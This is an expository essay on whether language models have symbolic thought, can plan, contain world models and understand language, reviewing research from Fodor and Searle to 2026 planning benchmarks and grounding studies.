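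The design of the network mattered much less than the variety of its training data. Even a simple network without attention heads developed a state that could be swapped in this way. The small transformers solved the puzzle differently from Llama. They had heads that marked a word as A or B, but instead of using the other two kinds of head, they gradually rotated their internal numbers until the right word was in position to be the output. So even this simple task does not require the procedure that Yang and colleagues found.

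By a strict standard, none of these systems fully implements symbols. In Llama, the states for A and B still carry some trace of the particular word, and one in ten of the edits to GPT-OSS failed. McCoy and colleagues take this as support for Smolensky's middle position. They also note that many networks have done badly with familiar words in new positions, such as "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence when it had only ever been the subject. Such a network may have built structured representations only for the combinations in its training data. But people would fail a strict test too. They judge an argument more leniently when they believe its conclusion, which a pure symbol system would not do. Griffiths and colleagues say that the field still needs a theory of when one system counts as implementing another, and until it has one, how close an approximation has to be is partly a matter of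 choice.

### From the only game to the best game

Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum made the fullest recent case for the language of thought in *The Best Game in Town* (2023). The title gives up Fodor's "only", and they accept that the mind may also use images, associations and something like neural networks. They list six properties of a language of thought:

- separate parts that keep their identity when they combine
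- roles that are independent of what fills them
- a structure that applies a predicate to a subject, as in "Mary is tall"
- logical operators such as "not" and "or"
- availability for many kinds of inference
- abstract content that is not tied to one sense

No single property is decisive. They argue that the six tend to occur together even where this would be unexpected if thought merely borrowed its structure from spoken language. For example, one-year-olds who see one of two toys disappear into a cup look longer if the cup later turns out to contain the wrong one, as though they had reasoned by elimination. Adults who see a word on a moving shape are quicker to recognise a picture of what the word names if it appears on that same shape, so the visual system seems to track what a thing is as well as what it looks like. This evidence comes from people and other animals, so it supports the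 claim that human minds contain such structures but does not show that every capable system must.

In one of the published commentaries, *Properties of LoTs: The Footprints or the Bear Itself?*, Sam McGrath, Jacob Russin, Ellie Pavlick and Roman Feiman ask whether the six properties are signs of a language of thought or what it consists of. If they are signs, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues need to say what underlying mechanism makes them occur together. If they are what it consists of, there is nothing further to discover, and a neural network with all six has a language of thought. McGrath and colleagues are right that this choice determines whether networks are rivals to the language of thought or possible examples of it.

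Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim has held up fairly well in a more abstract form, as a claim that a system must have certain properties, such as keeping roles separate from what fills them. That requirement excludes systems that only add up the words in a sentence or learn which word usually goes where, and the language models that researchers have examined meet it at least approximately. The claim that there must also be a mechanism with exact symbols remains undecided for people and looks doubtful for language models. Neither version supports the advice engineers once drew from it, that they would have to build the symbols in themselves.

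## Planning, search and world models

Planning means working out a series of actions before taking the first one, and often rejecting the step that looks best. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Taking C off and moving A straight onto B completes half the tower, but B can't go onto C until A comes off again. The plan that works is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

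A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and cannot change it later. Several prominent researchers concluded that such a system cannot plan. In their view, planning needs either a separate procedure that searches through possible actions, as chess programs do, or an explicit world model, a component that predicts the result of each action.

### LeCun's calculation

Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of convolutional networks and then chief AI scientist at Meta, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that language models "certainly can't plan". He argued that people work out what they want to say before they say it, often in a form that has little to do with words, whereas a language model produces one word after another without planning the answer.

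LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, proposed a design that would plan:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. A world model predicts the states that an imagined series of actions would lead to.
3. Cost modules score those states by how far they are from the goal and whether they break safety limits.
4. An actor searches for the series of actions with the lowest cost.

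In the lecture, LeCun also gave a mathematical argument that language models were "doomed". Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. He said that fixing this would require a major redesign.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that it rests on three assumptions. The error rate has to be the same for every token, the errors have to be independent of each other, and the model must never recover from one. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in the interview. But the third assumption matters most. Suppose that a model that has gone wrong has a probability *r*, at each token, of noticing and getting back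 on track. Its chance of being on track then never falls below *r* / (*r* + *e*), however much it writes. With *e* at 1% and *r* at 10%, that is 10/11, or about 91%:

| Tokens written | On track with *e* = 1%, no recovery | On track with *e* = 0.1%, no recovery | On track with *e* = 1%, *r* = 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 91% |
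| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 91% |

Whether a model can recover from an error depends on what it is writing. One wrong digit ruins a telephone number, but a wrong step in a calculation does no harm if the next sentence corrects it. Reasoning models, which developers began to release in late 2024, write out this kind of working at length before they answer. Reinforcement learning rewards them for correct final answers, so it also rewards correcting mistakes.

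*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumptions behind LeCun's formula on a task that needs no planning. Models were given a list of words with a number for each, then given one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Among those that had to answer without any working, however, even the best made a mistake within 15 steps more than half the time. Their error rate also rose as they went on, so for these models LeCun's formula was, if anything, too optimistic. To find out why the rate rose, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with correct or incorrect ones, and found that models made more mistakes when more of their earlier answers were wrong. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models did not.

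Compounding also makes small improvements valuable. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never recovers from a mistake, it has an even chance of finishing a task of ln(0.5) / ln(*p*) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An increase of less than one percentage point in accuracy therefore lets the model finish a task ten times as long with the same probability.

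LeCun also argued that a language model does the same amount of computation for every token, whether the question is easy or impossible, while people think longer about hard problems. He expected systems that plan their answers to appear within a few years, but with a blueprint "extremely different" from that of existing language models. Such systems arrived before the new blueprint did. Reasoning models still predict one token at a time, and they spend more computation on a hard problem by writing more tokens about it.

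### Kambhampati's outside checkers

Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on automated planning at Arizona State University, thought that language models could help with planning but not do it. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he argued that training a model on solved planning problems only turns planning into approximate retrieval from memory, so good answers afterwards would not show that the model can plan.

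Kambhampati and colleagues described an alternative in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). The language model proposes a plan, and a separate program checks it against a formal description of the actions. If an action is impossible, or the plan misses the goal, the program reports the fault and the model tries again. A plan that passes is certain to be valid if the description is correct.

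The checker provides the certainty that a plan is correct. Language models will still need one for this however much they improve, because a system that is sometimes wrong cannot guarantee its own work. But people plan without such certainty all the time. The claim that language models cannot plan without a checker is a separate one about performance, and Kambhampati's own group built the best-known test of it.

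### From five blocks to hundreds

The test, PlanBench, consists mostly of block-stacking problems like the one above, with at most five blocks. In 2023 GPT-4 solved about a third of them. Karthik Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues then disguised the same problems by giving the actions unrelated names, such as "attack" for picking up a block and "feast" for lifting one off another. The prompt included the rules, so the names should not have mattered to a planner. But GPT-4's score fell to about 4% at best, which was good evidence that it relied on familiar wording.

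In 2024 o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones, but only 24% of problems with six to twenty blocks. The five-block test had become too easy to settle the dispute, but the results on larger problems still seemed to support the sceptics.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set much harder problems and later updated the results with a 2026 model. They wrote 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including scheduling a lift, coordinating planetary rovers and stacking up to 477 blocks. Each model received a formal list of the available actions, including what each action requires and changes, and had one attempt at each task without tools. A program checked the plans but gave the models no feedback. Classical planners, which search through possible sequences of actions,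 had half an hour per task. In a second version of the tasks, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

| | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard classical planner | 204 | 204 |
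| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Memory of similar problems may have helped a little, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of task despite the random names. But memory cannot easily explain the model's results on the other four kinds, which it never recognised. It solved 134 of those tasks with random names, only seven fewer than with ordinary names.

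One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. If each step carried a 1% risk of an irreparable mistake, a plan that long would succeed about once in 35 million attempts. The model's error rate per step must have been far lower, or it must have corrected its mistakes while working out the plan.

The classical planners remain better in some ways. All three solved all 45 lift problems, compared with 36 for Gemini, and they solved roughly twice as many rover problems as Gemini did. They usually take seconds on a single processor, and some can guarantee the shortest plan, which no language model can. But the claim that language models cannot plan without an outside checker was wrong for these tasks. A weaker version of the claim still holds, because reinforcement learning needs something to grade the model's attempts. A checker of some kind therefore probably helped to train these models, although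 they had none during the test.

These results are weaker evidence about world models. The prompt contained the complete rules of each small world, so no model needed to have learned beforehand what its actions would do.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple revived the sceptical case with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on puzzles they could make steadily harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The models solved the puzzle with a few disks, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight, which take at least 127 and 255 moves. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a limit on the models' reasoning.

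One reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected that the test measured how long a list the models could write without a mistake. In a preliminary trial, several models were highly accurate when asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that some of the problems in the original study had no solution.

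Apple's researchers replied that the models had not simply run out of space for their answers. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before the models reached any length limit. This rules out the length limit as the cause, but a model that makes occasional random errors would also go wrong well before the end.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by giving the models the procedure, which uses the move number in binary to identify the disk to move. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so move 12 moves the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, following the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. Sinha and colleagues also attribute the failures to execution, since the models in Apple's study followed the correct plan for many moves before making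 a mistake.

LeCun was right about tasks in which every item in a long output has to be correct and nothing corrects the mistakes, because small errors then add up to failure. But this can be fixed without redesigning the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. The system gave each move to a fresh copy of the model as a separate problem, threw out suspicious-looking answers, and had copies vote until one answer was ahead by a set margin. If each vote is independently right 99% of the time, a wrong answer wins by four votes only about once in 96 million moves. Kambhampati could fairly point out that an outside program divided up the work and counted the votes, but nothing outside the models checked whether the moves were right.

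### Longer and more open-ended tasks

Unlike most work, puzzles have fixed rules and a definite goal. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, report on more realistic tasks, mostly in software. METR rates each model by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed the horizon doubling every four months. In its November 2026 update, METR added tasks that take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

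A long software task is hard to finish without some kind of planning, so these results are strong evidence against the claim that systems that predict one token at a time cannot plan. They are weaker evidence against the claim that such systems need outside checks, because a model that writes software can get those checks by running it and reading the error messages.

METR also tried tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff thought none of the new AI evaluations the models designed were useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, which is hard for tasks like these. This suggests the limit comes from how developers train the models, rather than from word-by-word prediction, though it doesn't prove that better training would remove it.

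### Choosing the rhyme first

A reasoning model might plan in its written working, by writing a draft, rereading it and improving it, without planning inside the network. LeCun's remark that language models do not plan their answers before producing them is a claim about what happens inside the network.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, as it wrote rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have started the second line with no ending in mind and looked for a rhyme only when it got there, which is what Lindsey and colleagues expected. They checked in three steps:

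1. They trained a second network to imitate the first using units, called features, that often stand for recognisable ideas. Tracing back from "rabbit", they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the second line began.
2. They then altered the original model's internal numbers. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model led up to "habit" with different words. The same kind of change at other points in the text had no effect on the last word.
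3. They forced "rabbit" or "green" on the model at the line break in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases the new line ended with that word. One poem's second line changed from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

The model had therefore picked a likely ending at the line break, without writing out any reasoning, and then led up to it word by word. Changing the plan changed the line, as in the look-ahead tests on a chess network, so the claim that a word-by-word predictor never plans is false.

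Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model did not always plan or because their tools missed some plans. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, studied couplets in three families of open models. In all three families, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the model's internal numbers at the line break, and more clearly in larger models. But when they altered those numbers, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on them, so a network can evidently contain information about its next rhyme without using it to plan.

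### A theorem about world models

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not need a world model. A robot can keep looking at the world and reacting to it, so the world can serve as its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that seems to refute this. Roughly, any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, and an observer could extract that model just from the agent's choice of actions.

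To see the idea of the proof, suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate 30% of the time, and that an observer wants to learn this probability from an agent.

1. The observer gives the agent an either-or goal for 100 pulls. It can press a red button and then succeed if the gate opens at most 10 times, or press a blue button and succeed if the gate opens more than 10 times.
2. Blue is the better bet, since about 30 openings are likely. A competent agent presses blue.
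3. The observer repeats this with 11, 12, 13 and so on in place of 10. The agent should switch to red at 30, where "at most" becomes the likelier outcome.
4. The switch at 30 out of 100 tells the observer that the gate opens about 30% of the time.

Doing the same for every action in every situation yields a complete table of what leads to what, which is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model. The agent need not be perfect. A mistaken choice costs it little only where the two options are about equally likely, so an agent that fails rarely has to switch near the right place. If *P* is the true probability of an outcome, the agent handles goals of up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible, then the error in the extracted probability is at most

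√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

With *P* = 0.3 and *δ* = 0.1, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the truth when *n* = 100 and within 0.7 when *n* = 10,000. An agent that can handle very long goals must therefore be a source of accurate information about its world, even if it fails fairly often.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see the whole state and reach any state from any other. It also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, agents that choose partly at random, and less general agents. In the original experiments, the method also worked fairly well on agents that failed completely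 at some goals, though it was tested only in an artificial world with 20 states.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the next step needs no world model. To do as well as possible, it has to know which action is most likely to work, but it doesn't need to know how likely that action is to work.

This is a necessity claim with the kind of support that Bar-Hillel's lacked. Like the bound on sorting, it covers designs that nobody has thought of yet. But it reveals very little about how the agent works. An agent could look up every move in an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and every possible history. It would satisfy the theorem, because an observer could work out the probabilities from its choices, yet it would never predict anything or compare two plans. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows that the agent's behaviour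 encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Brooks's robots had no explicit internal map, and the theorem does not show that they needed one.

Such theorems are easy to overstate. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a proof under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues point out that, under strong assumptions, the proof shows only that the best regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. A device that does the same thing in every state would count as a "model" by that standard. The 2025 theorem requires much more, since the extracted model has to predict what actions will do.

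Whether LeCun is right about world models therefore depends on what the term means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds that researchers still use it for several things, from learned simulators to video generators. If a world model is information about the effects of actions, then a general planner provably needs one under the theorem's assumptions. LeCun means a component that predicts the results of imagined actions, and nobody built one into the language models that rival classical planners. According to *World Models* (2026), a page that collects his recent talks, he accepts that language models are useful for writing code but still maintains that they cannot predict the consequences of their actions.

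The claim about search has held in a more abstract form. Models that had to answer almost immediately did badly on long problems. Models that do well on them first write out attempts, check them and change their approach. This is a kind of search, but the models learned it in training and carry it out one token at a time.

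## Understanding and experience of the world

A language model can plan how to stack hundreds of blocks without having touched one. Several philosophers and linguists have argued that such a system does not understand the word "block", however well it uses the word. John Searle thought it lacked something in the physical workings of the brain, while others have said it lacks senses, or the link between words and what speakers mean by them. Some of these claims are about what counts as understanding, and others are about what such a system can do.

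### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt, and storms out without paying. A program with a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants could work out that he did not eat the hamburger, even though this was not in the text. Some researchers took this to mean that the program literally understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, rejected this claim with a thought experiment.

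Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to pass out in response to the ones that come in, and he identifies the characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are sending in stories and questions, and he is sending back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so in his view it doesn't understand Chinese either.

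Researchers at Berkeley gave what Searle called the systems reply. They argued that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that this doesn't follow, because part of a person can do things that the person can't. For example, the brain works out distances from small differences between the two eyes' images, a calculation few people could do themselves. Searle thought it absurd that a man who knows no Chinese might contain a second subsystem that does. He wrote that such a subsystem would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", but this assumes the point in dispute.

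The thought experiment also makes the program seem much simpler than it would have to be. GPT-3 had 175 billion connection strengths, and using each one takes about two arithmetic operations per token. A man doing one operation a second would need about 11,000 years to produce each token. Intuitions about someone looking up rules in a book may not be reliable for a process like that.

In the robot reply, researchers at Yale proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would be connected to things in the world. Searle answered that he could be inside the robot too. Some of the symbols he received would come from the camera, and some he sent out would move the legs, but he would not know this and would still only be matching shapes. He added that the reply's proponents had given up the original claim by admitting that understanding takes more than handling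 symbols.

Searle assumed from the start that the answers were perfect, so he made no claim about performance. He held that anything that understands must have causal powers equal to the brain's, but he did not claim that only neurons can understand. He left it as an empirical question whether Martians made of different stuff might have those powers.

### Grounding and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a related difficulty, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more characters, never to the things the characters stand for. The symbols in such a system have meaning only for someone who already understands them. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad was criticising only symbolic programs, whereas Searle was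 also criticising neural networks.

Harnad also proposed a solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises. A system first learns to tell sensory inputs apart, then learns which features identify each category and names it. Once it has a basic set of names, it can build the rest of its vocabulary by combining them. A system that has learned to recognise horses and stripes could learn what a zebra is from a description. Most words would then need no direct experience, though the proposal leaves open how large the basic set has to be.

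Harnad's claim that ungrounded symbols have no meaning of their own is the definitional part of his view. But in 1989 he also made a suggestion about performance, that a machine might need a robot's abilities even to pass the Turing test, in which it must converse in writing so well that people can't tell it from a person. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 took the model for the person 73% of the time. This doesn't refute Harnad, who had in mind a test that could last a lifetime, but it makes his suggestion much less plausible. In *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, he still holds that language models lack grounding, and suggests that their coherence may come from constraints built into human language that show up at a large enough scale.

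Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one speaker will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place.

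Bender and Koller thought the octopus could manage small talk but would fail when something new came up. If the other islander sent instructions for a coconut catapult and asked how well it worked, the octopus could only offer vague praise. If the islander had only some sticks to fend off an angry bear and asked for help, the octopus would have no idea what to suggest.

In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defined meaning as the relation between what people say and what they intend to communicate, which is usually about something other than language. A system trained only on text gets one side of this relation, so they concluded that it cannot learn meaning. Their conclusion depends partly on this definition, but also on whether text contains enough information to work out what it is about. That is an empirical question, like whether the speech children hear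 contains enough information to work out its grammar.

### Winograd schemas

Before language models became good at conversation, many researchers thought they had a written test that would require real understanding. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, gave this example:

- "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Which object is too big?
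- "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small." Which object is too small?

The answer is the trophy in the first case and the suitcase in the second. Only one word changes, so a program can't succeed by always picking the first noun or the nearest one. The designers also tried to exclude pairs that word associations would give away, such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", where a program only has to know that pills can't be pregnant. Levesque and colleagues thought that a large collection of text "would likely not help much" with a proper schema. A reader has to know what happens when one object is too big to go into another, and they called the use of such knowledge thinking.

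This resembles Bar-Hillel's argument about the box in the pen, and for a while the evidence seemed to support it. In the only contest, held in 2016, the best of six programs got 58% of the questions right, when guessing would have scored about half. The method that succeeded three years later used language models trained on a lot of ordinary text, often with extra training on similar pronoun problems. In a typical version, the program replaces the pronoun with each noun in turn and checks which sentence the model gives a higher probability. "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too big" should get a higher probability than the version in which the suitcase is too big. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best score on the standard set rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. People get about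 95%.

Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped create the challenge, were among those who now concluded that passing it does not show common sense. They had evidence for this and were not just changing the definition. About 14% of the sentences turned out to be solvable by association after all. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, which association can solve because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. Some answers had also probably got into the models' training text, and scores fell considerably when other researchers corrected for such problems.

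Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that people would find clever tricks for the schemas without solving the problem of understanding. He was right that the test was too narrow. But the technique that beat it was more general than a trick, since the same kind of training later produced systems that could translate, write programs and hold a conversation. The claim that a large collection of text would not help was wrong. The claim that a program needs background knowledge held up better, as it did for translation, because the successful models had learned a lot of it from text.

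### Bears and arithmetic

Bender and Koller also tried some of their examples on GPT-2. It gave useless advice about the bear, and it couldn't complete "Three plus five equals". They argued that such arithmetic was beyond any model trained only on text. In the same year as their paper, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was trained only on text. After seeing some worked examples, it correctly answered every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test and 80% of the three-digit ones.

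Current models also give sensible advice about bears, but this is a less fair test of the octopus argument, because they have read far more about bears than the octopus would ever have overheard. Bender and Koller meant the octopus to show something about language models, though, so this difference weakens their comparison. The newly invented catapult is a better test, because no amount of reading would cover it. Models can now follow rules for unfamiliar worlds, as they did in the planning tests where every name was a random string. But those rules were complete and exact, whereas someone building a catapult from a friend's message has to work out many details about ropes and coconuts that the message leaves out.

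Another of Bender and Koller's examples is still largely untested. They considered it unfair to train a model on Java code alone, with no sample inputs or outputs, and then ask what a program would produce. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of about four in five short Python functions when it could reason step by step. But its training text presumably included many explanations of code and examples of what code outputs, so GPT-4 did not meet their condition. They also allowed that a model could learn some meaning from data that connects words to something else. Many current models train on images, and on rewards that depend on whether their code works, so even a perfect score from them wouldn't refute the claim about text alone.

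### What words can teach about the senses

People who are blind from birth learn about colour mainly from what others say. John Locke thought they could learn facts about colours but not understand them, and he told of a blind man who decided that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but they were just as good at judging whether two things of the same kind would share a colour. Both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars were, and they gave similar reasons. They also made similar judgements about invented objects.

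Blind people have other senses and a body, so these results don't show what someone could learn from words alone. Language models trained only on text are a stricter test. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how such models represent colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look to people. The two matched to a significant extent, though more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained a simple program to read locations from the internal numbers of Meta's Llama 2 as it processed place names. The program recovered latitude and longitude fairly accurately for places around the world, but did much worse with landmarks in New York City.

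A system can know how colours or places relate to one another without knowing which colour is red. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether language models could connect words to what they refer to, using small grids of text. They showed a model which direction in the grid was "left", for example, and tested whether it could then identify "right". GPT-3 often could, while smaller models struggled. So a system that has learned these relations from text may need only a few examples to connect them to something outside language. This fits Harnad's idea that a small set of grounded words can support many others, although GPT-3 learned the other words first, and the grid was also made of text.

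If experience matters, models without it should differ from people in some measurable way. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* points out that if they don't, there is little reason to say that grounding matters. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, looked for such differences in ratings of about 4,400 words. People had rated how exciting or pleasant each word was, for example, how much they experienced the thing it named through each sense, and how much they did so by moving various parts of the body. The researchers asked four models to give the ratings that people would give. They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another:

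| Kind of feature | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | Gemini | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Not tied to a sense or movement (7) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Movement (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each number is the count of features for which the researchers found no sign that the model did worse. This test is fairly easy to pass, because individual people's ratings vary a lot and a model can do well just by giving the typical answer. Three of the four models still failed it for every sense and every kind of movement.

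GPT-4 and Gemini trained on images as well as text. Compared with the older text-only model from the same company, each improved most on features related to sight, including how easy something is to picture. This suggests the images helped, although the newer models also differed in other ways.

Later work makes the role of images less clear. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o-mini, which also accepts images. Its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Training it on human ratings raised its score from 0.19 to 0.72 on a measure of how similarly the model and people arrange words by sensory and movement features. Training only on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved its English ratings and helped with movement.

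The training gave GPT-4o-mini no new senses, so something other than a lack of experience caused much of its earlier failure. It may already have had much of the information without using it for ratings. However, the improvement largely failed to carry over from question answering to ratings, and the human ratings it learned from were reports by people with bodies.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a similar difference between what models can say when asked directly and what they bring up themselves. They gave 21 models abstract words such as "justice" and asked for the properties or situations that came to mind. People often mention feelings and inner states, but the models did so much less and relied more on associated words. The models also differed from people in which words prompted which kinds of answer. On this pattern, the best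 model's correlation with people was about 0.37, against an estimated 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models were not reliably better. When asked directly how strongly words relate to colour, emotion and so on, the best model reached about 0.76, compared with 0.89 for people, and larger models did better.

The models in that study included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, all of which can process images, so being able to process images has not made their associations humanlike. These studies show that the models differ from people, but not that they lack an ability, since a system can have unusual associations and still answer questions about justice correctly. The claim that a system needs senses to know about the sensory world has failed for much of colour and geography. It is undecided for touch, smell and movement, because matching people's ratings is a poor substitute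 for a test of what the system can do with the knowledge.

### Correct definitions and wrong answers

A person who can define a concept can usually apply it too, and exams rely on this. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of language models. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

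"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still misjudged whether something was an example of it about 27% of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. It also failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example.

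This is better evidence against humanlike understanding than a low score would be, because the models contradicted their own explanations. But Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who gives a correct definition has understood the concept. Many teachers would disagree, because students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one in an unfamiliar game. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Even so, the best models of 2026 were still inconsistent, and did noticeably worse on *Humanity's First Exam* when they had to be right every time.

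Such failures matter to anyone who relies on a model, because a good explanation from a model is weaker evidence that it will do the task than one from a person. They also support a claim about performance that better models could refute.

### Claims that no performance can refute

These results don't affect Searle's argument, because it applies even to a perfect speaker of Chinese and therefore applies however well a model performs. They also don't affect the claims that ungrounded symbols have no meaning of their own and that meaning is a relation to something outside the text.

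Anyone who relies on a claim protected in this way cannot cite a model's mistakes in support of it, because the claim would be just as true of a model that made none. If GPT-2's useless advice about the bear was evidence that it didn't understand, then later models' good advice is evidence that they do, at least to some extent. The claim also implies no limit on what a machine can do, so someone who needed a letter translated from Chinese could rely on Searle's room.

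It also becomes hard to say what would settle the question. Searle compared it to whether photosynthesis could work with a different chemistry, but photosynthesis makes sugar, which a chemist can measure. He agreed that it would be rational to attribute understanding to a robot that behaved just like a person, until one learned that a program produced its behaviour. So behaviour counts as evidence of understanding in Martians and animals, but stops counting once a program explains it. Searle named no other measurement that could show whether understanding was present.

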